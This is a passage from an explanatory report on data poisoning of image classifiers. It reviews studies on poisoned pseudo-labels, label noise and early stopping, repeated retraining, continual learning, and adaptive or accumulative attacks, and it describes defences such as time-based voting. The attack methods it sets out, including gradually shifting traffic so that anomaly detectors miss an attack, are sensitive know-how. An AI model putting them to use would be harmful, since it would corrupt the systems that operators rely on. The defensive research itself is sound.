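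*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the average success of such attacks from 84.7% to 1.8% without losing accuracy on clean images. The method blurs the training images slightly to weaken fine patterns. Early in training, it teaches the model which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to instead of which one it does, because a pattern is harder to link to the absence of many classes than to the presence of one. Later, it blends unlabelled images with labelled ones from various classes, so that the pattern no longer appears with only one class. If the only classes are "dog" and "other", the early step does not help, because "not a dog" means the same as "other". The blurring and blending should still help, but the paper did not test them on two classes.

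### Pretraining without labels

A network can also learn features from unlabelled images. In contrastive learning, a common method, the training program makes two distorted copies of each image and trains the network to produce similar features for the two copies and different features for different images. If the operator then freezes the earlier layers, only the last layer trains on labelled images.

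An attacker who poisons this stage could do damage that correct labels can't repair. If the network gives some dogs the same features as lorries, the last layer can't separate them. The operator may also have downloaded the network and never seen the images it was trained on.

In the simulated attack on LAION-400M described earlier, a tiny share of poisoned data was often enough to change the model's answer for a chosen image. The model had learned to give a picture and its caption similar features, which is a form of contrastive learning. Captions provide much of the information that labels would, so the experiment gives some idea of the risk but doesn't show how much harm pictures alone can do. Carlini expects training without any labels to be about as vulnerable as pseudo-labelling. Wang and colleagues found that some backdoor patterns designed for label-free training also worked against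 pseudo-labelling.

A clean pretrained network can also help an attacker who has a copy. Carlini used one to compute a slightly altered version of the target image that the network misclassified, and started the chain from that image. This made the chain much shorter, and the wrong label reached the target quickly. With 0.1% poison, the attack worked in eight of ten attempts.

### What a plain flood does

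The attacks described so far in this section aim at chosen or marked images, and the studies of pseudo-labelling report almost normal accuracy on all other images. They therefore provide evidence about targeted poisoning and backdoors, but little evidence about indiscriminate poisoning. The evidence on general accuracy comes from experiments in which researchers added ordinary unlabelled pictures from the wrong classes. Nobody designed those pictures to do harm, so a skilled attacker might do more damage with the same number.

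In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained models to recognise six kinds of animal, with 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of the four were among the six animals. Unlabelled images from other classes could make a model less accurate than one trained on the labelled images alone. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for each mixture, and they note that doing so might have reduced the difference.

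He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object to this kind of test. If the total number of unlabelled images is fixed, every wrong-class image replaces a useful one, so accuracy may fall only because there are fewer useful images. The objection is fair, but it can't explain why a model would be less accurate than one trained with no unlabelled images.

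He and colleagues kept the useful images and added wrong-class ones. They trained models on 100 labelled images from five CIFAR-10 classes and took the wrong-class images from the other five, including dogs. The table shows the accuracy of some of the 15 methods they tested. Training on the labelled images alone gave 61.7% accuracy.

| Method | No wrong-class images | Half of those available | All of them |
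|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pseudo-labelling | 67.7% | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| MixMatch | 73.1% | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 70.4% | 63.8% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 51.4% | 36.5% |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.6% | 61.8% |

When the researchers added all the wrong-class images, six of the 15 methods did worse than training on the labelled images alone. UASD, a method designed to withstand wrong-class images, lost no accuracy, but it hadn't benefited from the useful images either. Simple pseudo-labelling kept most of its small gain. FreeMatch lost 16.5 points when the researchers added the last fifth of the wrong-class images, so the decline isn't always gradual.

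The FixMatch figures are hard to interpret because, even without the flood, FixMatch did no better here than training on the labelled images alone. Sohn and colleagues got about 95% accuracy with 250 labels on a task with twice as many classes, so some part of this set-up, perhaps the network or the length of training, seems to have suited FixMatch badly.

In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) also kept the same useful images and varied only the number of images added from other collections. They used 40 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, and added up to 50,000 others. The table gives FixMatch's mean accuracy over five runs. With so few labelled images, the added images' share of the unlabelled pool is practically the same as the poison share.

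| Wrong-class share of the unlabelled pool | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar photographs | 71.3% | 71.0% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% | 62.5% |
| House numbers | 71.3% | 74.6% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| Random static | 71.3% | 75.6% | 76.5% | 71.3% | 69.1% | 69.0% |

Similar photographs lowered accuracy steadily, by about two percentage points for each tenth of the pool they made up beyond the first. House numbers made hardly any difference. Results varied by several points between runs, so the apparent gains from small amounts of static or house numbers may be due to chance. FlexMatch was the most accurate of the four methods when the pool was not flooded, but it lost the most accuracy to similar photographs, falling from 79.2% to 64.3%.

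Dilution cannot explain most of the nine points that FixMatch lost to similar photographs. It could explain some of the loss, because the number of training steps was fixed, so the model saw only half as many useful images when half of the pool was useless. But house numbers dilute the pool just as much as photographs do, and FixMatch lost less than one point to them.

The confidence threshold kept out most of the added images. Similar photographs and house numbers both passed it only about 2% as often as the useful images did, so the number that got through doesn't explain the difference in harm. A more likely explanation is that a photograph of a fox labelled "dog" changes the same weights that the model uses for real dogs, while a house number mostly changes other weights.

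Chen and colleagues argue that a model can be damaged inside without its accuracy showing it. When house numbers made up half the pool, the model's guesses on unlabelled images became far more concentrated in a few classes, although accuracy barely moved. But their measure of concentration includes the guesses for the house numbers. If the model puts most of those in one class, the measure rises even if the model classifies every other picture as well as before.

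Chen and colleagues' results may also differ from those of a full training run. They trained for about 51,000 steps, a twentieth as many as Sohn and colleagues, and their FixMatch reached 71% accuracy, compared with 89% for the original with equally few labels. They also report the best accuracy at any point in training, which would hide a decline near the end.

The two newer studies differ on which pictures do the most harm. In Chen and colleagues' tests, all four methods lost more accuracy from similar photographs than from handwritten digits. He and colleagues found the same for FixMatch, but most of their other methods lost more from digits. FlexMatch's accuracy, for example, fell from 77.0% to 64–68% with a single class of similar photographs, and to 59–62% with images of a single digit. The studies used different networks and numbers of labels, so an operator can't assume irrelevant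 pictures are harmless without testing the method in use.

A dog-versus-other classifier has no wrong-class images, because everything that isn't a dog belongs in "other". Even a large number of unlabelled house-number images is harmless if the model correctly guesses "other". Unlabelled foxes and wolves are more dangerous. If the labelled "other" images include none, the model may confidently guess "dog" for them, train on those guesses and produce more false alarms. Adding a few dozen labelled foxes and wolves to the "other" class would give the model examples that help correct those guesses.

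## How does accuracy change during a single training run on poisoned data?

A network trained on wrong labels is often more accurate partway through training than at the end. The usual explanation is that it first learns the features shared by most images of a class, such as dogs, and a minority of wrong labels hardly affects this. It then memorises the wrong labels of individual images, and its accuracy on new images falls. If this is right, an operator can limit the damage by ending training at the right epoch (early stopping). In experiments from 2026, this worked very well for some networks, while others lost little or no accuracy when trained to the end.

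### Patterns first, individual labels later

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 after giving every training image a random label. Several networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, but they did no better than guessing on test images. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels. Networks can therefore memorise labels unrelated to the images.

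Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, showed that networks memorise late in training. When they randomised 20 to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as the networks fitted the rest. The researchers also trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different starting weights. Networks trained on real labels tended to get the same images right, which suggests that these images share simple patterns. The images differed much less in difficulty when the labels were random.

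An image's pull on the weights is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the image's label. This suggests why the model learns shared patterns first. Suppose a fifth of a group of similar dogs are labelled "other". At the start, the model gives each image a probability of about 0.5 of being a dog, so all the images pull equally hard and the correctly labelled ones outweigh the rest by four to one. The dog score rises until that probability reaches 0.8, where the opposing pulls on the features the images share cancel out.

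But each photo also has details of its own, such as a patterned carpet, and no other photos counteract what the model learns from those. Training can still lower the loss by linking the details of each mislabelled photo to "other", and the model may then misclassify a new photo of a dog on a similar carpet. Until the model learns these links, mislabelled images have an unusually high loss, which some data filters use to find them.

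Networks don't always fit correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the first epochs, on both arithmetic problems and MNIST. They used the whole training set for each weight update, and they suggest that wrong labels were fitted faster because each mislabelled example influenced the weights more strongly. Most operators update the weights after every few hundred images, so it is unclear how much this finding matters in practice.

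### A small network on handwritten digits

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how much memorisation reduces accuracy. They relabelled some of the 60,000 MNIST training images with a random wrong digit, then trained a simple network with about 670,000 weights on the full set for 200 epochs. The table shows averages over ten runs.

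| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels were memorised | Test accuracy after 200 epochs | Wrong labels memorised after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 18 | 85.5% | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 20 | 65.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 21 | 43.0% | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 23 | 20.0% | 96% |

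At its best epoch, the network trained with 60% wrong labels was less than 4 percentage points behind the one trained on clean labels in accuracy, but by the end of training it was 55 points behind. The final accuracies are not far above the share of correct labels. A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would have an accuracy roughly equal to that share.

An operator who watched only training accuracy would see steady improvement even as accuracy on new images fell. With 20% wrong labels, the network at epoch 5 gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images, so it agreed with only 79% of the recorded labels. By epoch 200 it agreed with 99% of the recorded labels, but its accuracy on new images had dropped by 12 points.

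Baygorrea and Gomes got similar results with pictures of clothes and with three other ways of adjusting the weights. Each time, accuracy fell by between 36 and 40 points from its best to its final value, averaged over the four noise levels. However, all these networks had the same simple design, without the convolutional layers that most image classifiers use.

### Large deep networks may not get worse

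Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained convolutional networks of different depths and sizes on a task closer to the dog example. Their training set had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They trained the networks for 1,500 epochs and tested them on 2,000 new cats and dogs.

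Small or shallow networks, and models with frozen random features, became less accurate as they fitted the car labels. Large deep networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every car label, and their accuracy barely fell afterwards.

The test set contained no cars, so a network might fit the cars' labels without changing how it classified dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with 1,400 randomly labelled cats and dogs in place of the cars. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their best average accuracy after fitting all the random labels, although some then got visibly worse. With a more common training method, which randomly crops and mirrors the images and gradually reduces the size of each adjustment, all five types of network stayed close to their best accuracy.

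These results need two qualifications. About half of the random labels on cats and dogs were right by chance, so only 10% of the training set was mislabelled, half the lowest non-zero share in the digit experiments. Also, a network that doesn't get worse late in training can still be much less accurate than one trained on clean labels. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the share of randomly labelled cars up to 80%, accuracy levelled off at substantially different levels, without a marked late decline.

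By contrast, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, report that accuracy generally peaked early and later fell significantly across seven combinations of network and image set. One of these was ResNet-18, a fairly deep network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They corrupted more of the labels than Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did in their cat-and-dog repeat. They also stopped training once a network had fitted at least 99% of its labels, so they would have missed any later recovery. It is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

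A network may retain what it learned first even when its accuracy falls. Ketha and Ramaswamy built simple classifiers from the features in a network's inner layers, using the same partly wrong labels. After accuracy peaked, the best of these classifiers usually lost less accuracy than the network. In many cases, they could recover some accuracy by editing the weights of the network's last layer, without further training.

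### A theory of when stopping helps

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a simpler, exactly solvable model to explain how training to the end could be best. The model scores a new image by comparing it with every training image, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. For very large datasets, the kernel acts as if it had a shared part and an individual part. The shared part lets one image's label influence the scores of other images, which is how the model learns a general rule. The individual part affects only the image itself, so the model can use it to fit a random label without changing its other answers.

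Let R be the strength of the shared part divided by that of the individual part, and let ε be the fraction of labels that are random. Early stopping helps if

R > 1 / (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The right-hand side is 1.06 when 10% of labels are random, 0.69 at 20% and 0.30 at 40%, so early stopping helps a wider range of kernels as the share of random labels grows. Training set size affects how much early stopping helps, but not whether it helps.

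This gives three cases:

- If R is above the limit, the model can't fit the random labels without disturbing its answers for other images, and accuracy eventually falls.
- If R is below the limit, accuracy improves until the end of training, but the model learns the general rule less well than it could with a better kernel.
- If R is exactly at the limit, the model fits every random label and ends with the lowest error that any of these kernels reaches at any time.

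Even when stopping training early helps, the gain can be small. For one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examined in detail, stopping early helped only when more than 26% of labels were random, and the gains they reported were between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. A well-chosen penalty on large weights worked better than stopping at the best moment. The theory shows that fitting random labels need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't explain how large deep networks come to behave this way.

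### When the wrong labels form a pattern

Both 2026 studies of early stopping rely mainly on random labels, but an attacker can choose labels that aren't random. If an attacker relabels 80% of the huskies as "other", the network learns "other" first because the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones by four to one. Early stopping should then give no protection. A network could learn a backdoor mark just as early, because many poisoned images share it.

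Weaker one-way mislabelling also makes even an ideal classifier miss more dogs. Early stopping may keep the network from memorising individual labels, but it can't correct this bias, which comes from the labels as a whole.

In the closest test, Baygorrea and Gomes moved 10 to 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit. With 40% moved, the network assigned about a fifth of the training images to the next digit after a single epoch, at nearly the same rate whether or not those images were mislabelled. It was making the planted error before it had memorised individual images. Accuracy later fell by an average of 18 points from its peak, and good rules for when to stop training avoided nearly all of that fall. But each digit gained about as many mislabelled images as it lost, so the test did not involve one-way mislabelling, and the prediction for dogs labelled "other" rests on theory.

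Accidental errors can also be harder to separate from the real pattern. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected mislabelled images from web searches and found that these images looked more like correct examples of the class than randomly mislabelled images do. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) notes that training methods often work better on random errors than on realistic ones if they assume that networks fit clean labels first.

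Some targeted attacks need a long training run. In one of Carlini's experiments with a chain of unlabelled images, the wrong label reached its target only around epoch 80. Stopping well before then might have prevented the error, but accuracy on other images would probably have been lower.

### Choosing when to stop

The usual way to choose a stopping point is to test the model on separate validation images after every epoch and keep the version with the best score. Baygorrea and Gomes compared this rule with others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best epoch.

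| Stopping rule | 20% wrong labels | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best score on 1,000 validation images with equally noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Label Wave needs no validation images. It counts the training images whose predicted label changes from one epoch to the next. This number falls while the network learns the general pattern and rises again when memorisation begins, so its first low point is used to choose the epoch. With clean labels, this method lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

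Validation labels with random errors worked well because such errors lower the score of every epoch in much the same way, whereas one-way errors lower some epochs' scores more than others. Suppose a quarter of the dogs in the validation set are labelled "other". If the model recognises one more dog, its score goes up by one when the label is "dog" but down by one when the label is "other", so the average gain is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Getting one more image of something else right adds a full point. The score therefore favours epochs at which the model misses dogs. If half of the validation dogs are mislabelled, the average gain from recognising another dog is zero.

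An operator who suspects poisoning therefore needs validation images with checked labels. These should be separate from the trusted test set, because the best of many scores on the same images tends to be slightly higher than the model's true accuracy. Large deep networks may reach their best accuracy late, so it is safer to save a copy of the model after each epoch and train to the end than to stop at the first decline. The operator can then keep the copy with the highest balanced accuracy on the checked images.

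## How does accuracy fall when the model is retrained again and again?

When an attacker adds mislabelled dog images in every retraining round, the effect on accuracy depends partly on whether the operator also adds clean images. If the operator adds none, balanced accuracy hardly changes for several rounds and then collapses. If clean images keep arriving, accuracy levels off unless the share of poisoned images keeps rising or the model's own errors get into its training data.

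### Round by round

In the earlier example of 5,000 dog images and 5,000 other images, suppose an attacker adds 500 randomly chosen dog images labelled "other" in each round. The operator keeps every image and retrains an ideal classifier from scratch each time. In the first case, no new clean images arrive. In the second, each round also adds 1,000 correctly labelled images of each class.

| Round | Mislabelled dogs so far | Balanced accuracy, no new clean images | Balanced accuracy, 2,000 new clean images per round |
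|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 8 | 4,000 | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| 9 | 4,500 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50.0% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 25,000 | 50.0% | 92.9% |

The first case repeats the earlier calculation for a single training set, with rounds in place of image counts. In the second case, after r rounds an image has to be

(5,000 + 1,000r) / (5,000 + 500r)

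times as likely under "dog" as under "other" before the classifier answers "dog". This ratio is 1.5 after ten rounds and approaches 2 but never reaches it, so balanced accuracy levels off near 92.8%. The poison share of the whole training set rises only until it matches the share in the new data, which is 500 in 2,500, or 20%.

With a steady poison share, accuracy therefore levels off at a value that depends on the mixture in each round. If each round adds c correctly labelled dogs and m mislabelled ones, the ratio approaches c / (c − m). With 900 mislabelled dogs a round, the ratio approaches 10 and balanced accuracy approaches 87.8%. With 1,200 a round, the mislabelled dogs outnumber the new correct ones and eliminate the original lead of 5,000 by round 25, after which the classifier never predicts "dog".

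An attacker can also raise the share gradually, adding 100 mislabelled dogs in the first round, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and so on. Balanced accuracy is then 93.1% after ten rounds, 89.8% after 20 and 76.6% after 23, and it reaches 50% in round 24. This decline takes longer than the one without clean data, but most of it still comes in the last four rounds.

### Keeping all the data or only recent rounds

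An operator who deletes old images also deletes old poison, but has fewer clean images to outweigh new poison. Suppose an attacker adds 900 mislabelled dog images per round for ten rounds and then stops, while 1,000 clean dog images and 1,000 clean images of other things arrive every round. One operator keeps every image, and another keeps only those from the last five rounds. The original 10,000 images count as five earlier rounds.

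| Round | Balanced accuracy, all data | Balanced accuracy, last five rounds | Dogs missed, all data | Dogs missed, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 87.8% | 9.7% | 23.2% |
| 10 (attack ends) | 92.4% | 87.8% | 11.6% | 23.2% |
| 11 | 92.6% | 91.6% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| 15 | 92.9% | 93.3% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| 25 | 93.2% | 93.3% | 8.4% | 6.7% |

The classifier of the operator with the short window suffers the full damage within five rounds and recovers completely within five rounds of the attack ending. The classifier of the operator who keeps all the data loses less than a percentage point of accuracy, but 15 rounds after the attack ends, it still misses more dogs than it did before the attack. If the attack never stopped, both classifiers would end up at 87.8% accuracy, so keeping all the data slows the damage but doesn't reduce its final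 size.

The difference is larger when many mislabelled images arrive at once. If 5,000 mislabelled dog images arrive in a single round, they cancel out every correct dog label in the five-round window, and the classifier stops predicting "dog". If the operator has kept 20 rounds of clean data, with 25,000 correctly labelled dog images, the same 5,000 mislabelled images lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

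Old data can also be out of date. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained a classifier to sort news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories and tested it on each following month. Training on the latest month alone gave 54.1% accuracy and training on the latest twelve gave 53.2%, but the effect varied by category. Using twelve months instead of one lowered accuracy on world news from 59.0% to 25.6% and raised it on travel from 52.3% to 62.3%. The appearance of dogs changes more slowly than the news, so an operator of a dog classifier probably loses little accuracy by keeping old images.

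### Keeping the model but not the images

Some operators keep no old images. In continual learning, the operator updates the current weights with each new batch of data, which saves storage and computing time. But even without an attacker, the model tends to forget what it learned from earlier batches.

In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested how one poisoned batch affects such a model. They split CIFAR-10 into five rounds of two classes each and poisoned only the third. The attacker couldn't see the model or any other round, and left the labels correct. In the more harmful version, the attacker applied a distortion such as blurring to every image of one of the two classes, so the network could tell the classes apart by the distortion without learning what the objects looked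 like. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after all five rounds for two models. One trained on all the data at once, and the other used Learning without Forgetting, a standard method for updating a network without its old images.

| | Classes from rounds 1–2 | Classes from round 3 (poisoned) | Classes from rounds 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data together, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
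| All data together, poisoned | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
| Updated round by round, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| Updated round by round, poisoned | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

When the model was trained on all the data at once, the damage stayed within the poisoned classes. When it was updated in rounds, the damage spread to classes it had already learned and to classes it had yet to learn, even though the later rounds used clean data.

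A dog-versus-other classifier would probably lose less accuracy, because every round contains the same two classes and a clean round trains the model on dogs again. The attack also needed nearly complete control of the round. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, distorting 80% of the images in half of a round's classes did far less harm than distorting all of them.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, explain mathematically when such damage lasts. They study methods that penalise each update for moving the weights far from their previous values. In their simplest case the model is a single number. If an attacker shifts every round's data by Δ, the model's average error after a round is

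new error = k × old error + (1 − k) × Δ,

where k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the update gives to the old model. With k = 0.8 and Δ = 1, the error is 0.20 after one round, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, and it levels off at 1. A larger k slows the approach but doesn't lower the plateau. The operator could avoid the error by never updating, but then the model would learn nothing. Hu and Duan prove that no method of this kind can guarantee convergence to the right answer if the attacker shifts the data in a fixed fraction of all rounds.

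When an attacker poisons only a limited number of rounds, later clean rounds can dilute the effect. Hu and Duan's defence compares the last two weight updates after removing the influence of everything earlier. If the result is much larger than its recent average, the operator restores the model from two rounds before, since either update could be the poisoned one. For linear models with poisoned labels, they prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned rounds and T is the total number of rounds. With ten poisoned rounds, the bound is therefore one tenth as large over 1,000 rounds as over 100.

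The defence detected every attack in two tests, each with 10 of 100 rounds poisoned. One test used CIFAR-100 with a frozen pretrained network, and the other used CIFAR-10 with a small network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

Pawlak and colleagues' method also saves a copy of the network before each round and restores it if a test on the network's activations flags the round as poisoned, but the test was less reliable. When attacks distorted all the classes in a round, the test detected 80% of them and classified 92.3% of all rounds correctly. When attacks distorted half the classes, it detected 60% and classified 86.2% of all rounds correctly. Since 92% of the rounds were clean, a test that never flagged any would have been 92% accurate.

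A compromise is to keep a small sample of old images and mix it into each update. In Hu and Duan's experiments, a method that did this withstood rare attacks better than an undefended method that only penalised changes to the weights. It did worse when the attacker added noise in most rounds.

### When the model labels its own training data

The cases so far have used clean images with correct labels. If the operator instead trains the next model on the current model's pseudo-labels, the next model learns the current model's errors.

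Suppose 2,500 mislabelled dog images have moved the classifier's threshold from 0 to 0.23, reducing its balanced accuracy to 92.8%. The attacker then stops, and 5,000 new images of dogs and 5,000 of other things arrive without labels. The classifier labels every new image that scores below 0.23 "other" and every one above it "dog", which mislabels about 510 of the dogs and about 210 of the others. The next ideal classifier therefore learns exactly the same threshold. Correct labels would have lowered the threshold to 0.10 in one round and brought it closer to 0 in each later round.

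For a single breed, this can turn a narrow majority of wrong labels into a permanent error. Suppose the training set contains 100 husky images labelled "dog", and an attacker adds 120 labelled "other" in round 1. Rounds 2 and 3 each add 200 new husky images, and the attacker adds no more. The table shows how many husky images have each label, assuming that the classifier gives new huskies whichever label is more common.

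| After round | "dog" / "other", people label new images | "dog" / "other", model labels new images | Same, but the attacker added only 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 120 | 100 / 120 | 100 / 80 |
| 2 | 300 / 120 | 100 / 320 | 300 / 80 |
| 3 | 500 / 120 | 100 / 520 | 500 / 80 |

The classifier recognises huskies again after round 2 if people label the new images. But if it labels them itself, the 120 poisoned images grow to 520 wrongly labelled ones by round 3. Deleting the attacker's images then no longer helps, because the 400 that the model mislabelled still outnumber the correct ones. If the attacker adds only 80 images, the model's own labelling instead reduces the share of poisoned images.

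A cautious labelling rule can do more harm than the poison. Suppose the operator labels a new image "dog" only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.8, and labels everything else "other". Because 2,500 of the 7,500 dogs in the training data are mislabelled, even an ideal classifier gives the most obvious dog a probability of no more than 0.67. The operator therefore labels all 10,000 new images "other", and the next classifier never labels an image "dog". Balanced accuracy falls from 92.8% to 50% in one round, with no new poison.

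The same rule can cause a gradual decline without an attacker. Suppose a clean model labels the new images by this rule and the operator trains the next model only on those images. The threshold moves from 0 to 0.46, where the old model's probability reached 0.8, and balanced accuracy falls from 93.3% to 91.3%. With an ideal classifier, the decline would stop there, because the new labels split cleanly at 0.46. But a real model's probability changes gradually near its threshold. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 over the same distance as before, balanced accuracy falls to 85.5% in the second round and 77.2% in the third, when the model misses 45% of dogs.

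Researchers have observed this kind of decline in test-time adaptation, in which a model in use keeps adjusting its weights to the unlabelled images it receives. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes how accuracy gradually falls as a model repeatedly trains on its own noisy labels. The paper proposes resetting some of the network's layers when the model's answers become more concentrated in a few classes than they have been so far, and choosing those layers by the size of the increase. A holiday season with few dog photos might also trigger a reset in a dog classifier.

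The timing of a reset matters. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that resetting at random moments did not keep accuracy high over a long period. Its method tries to choose a better moment by comparing how the current model and an earlier version classify the same images.

Studies disagree about how easily an attacker can exploit test-time adaptation. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites experiments in which a few poisoned images substantially lowered the accuracy of adapting models. But Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such results can depend on assuming the attacker has unrealistic advantages, such as access to other users' images. Under more realistic conditions, they found these models more robust than earlier work had suggested.

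### Attackers who respond to each update

An attacker who watches the model can adjust the poison from round to round. Much of the early work on this concerned anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything else. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied attackers who manipulate the training traffic so that the detector misses a later attack. They can add a little unusual traffic, wait until the detector has retrained and treats it as normal, and then add more. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, from the same group, an attacker who takes moderately longer can add far less traffic this way.

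This gradual approach doesn't work against every detector. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried it on neural networks that monitor industrial equipment and found them more resistant. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical limits for a simpler detector, which compares new data with a running average. An attacker with full control of the traffic can poison this detector effectively, but the operator can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult by restricting the attacker.

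When a model updates after every example, the position of the poisoned examples also matters. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, tested attacks on linear classifiers that had already trained on clean data. The attacker knew the whole stream of 400 examples in advance and could alter a limited number of them. The streams included handwritten digits, pictures of sandals and boots, and emails.

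The best position for poisoned examples depended on how the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, changed over time. When only the final classifier mattered and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the best attacks found in the search targeted examples near the end of the stream. When the learning rate fell quickly, they targeted examples at the beginning and were more effective. Flipping labels alone did less damage than the best planned attack. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the weights from the second half of the stream, so that no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, but they did not test this.

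Real attackers don't know which images will arrive next, but this is only a small handicap. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) models an attacker who is penalised for every change to the data and for every step at which the model is far from a chosen target. In a small simulation, the total penalty was 3,643 with no attack. An attacker who minimised only the immediate penalty at each step reduced the total to 3,372. One who planned 100 steps ahead, using guesses about future data, reduced it to 1,265, almost matching the 1,256 of an attacker who knew the future data. The attacker who planned ahead made large changes early to push the model towards the target, then small ones to keep it there, so an operator might have the best chance of noticing such an attack near its start.

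In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that does little visible damage until the final update. They first trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs. They then applied 1,000 poisoned updates, which kept accuracy roughly normal while moving the weights towards a point where learning from one particular later batch would damage the model. Accuracy after these updates was still 82.1%. One more update, on a batch of clean images, cut it to 27.7%. When they skipped these earlier updates and poisoned only the final batch, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 72.1%.

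This result comes from a simulation of federated learning, where many devices train one model together and the attacker tampers directly with the weight updates the devices send. When the attacker could only alter pixels, the final update lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 points. With 10% of each batch poisoned, the stronger version of the attack reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 75.1%.

The attack also depends on the exact order of updates and on access to the current weights. Retraining from scratch on shuffled images removes that order, and the pre-release tests described earlier should catch a damaged model. The attack is therefore mainly a risk to services that continuously update a live model.

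### Using the date of each image

Most defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned images, which an attacker with many accounts may exceed. Wang and Feizi instead limit the attacker's time. They assume that an attacker can't backdate an image, which holds if the operator records when each one arrives. They measure how long before the end of data collection the attack began and how long it lasted.

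Under their defence, the operator trains a separate model on each month's data and classifies a new image by a vote among the latest 24 models. An attack that began five months ago can have changed at most five of them, however many images the attacker uploaded. With two classes and all 24 models in agreement, an attack that began up to 11 months ago cannot change the result. If only 20 of the 24 voted "dog", the limit is seven months, because even if all seven affected models switched their votes from "dog", "dog" would still win by 13 to 11.

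On the news headlines, the method guaranteed the correct answer for a sizeable share of test items against attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Voting reduced accuracy only slightly. It also needs little extra training, because the operator trains one new model a month and reuses the rest. Wang and Feizi did not test the method on images, and an operator who receives only a few dozen dog images a month could not train a good model on a single month's data.

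Voting by date works well when many mislabelled images arrive at once. The 5,000 mislabelled dogs that disabled the classifier with a five-round window would change only one vote in 24. But voting doesn't help when an attacker adds mislabelled images steadily. If every month brings 1,000 clean dogs, 1,000 clean others and 500 mislabelled dogs, each monthly model learns the same biased threshold, and the vote gives the same 92.8% balanced accuracy as a single model.

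## Can poisoned images be found by examining the training set?

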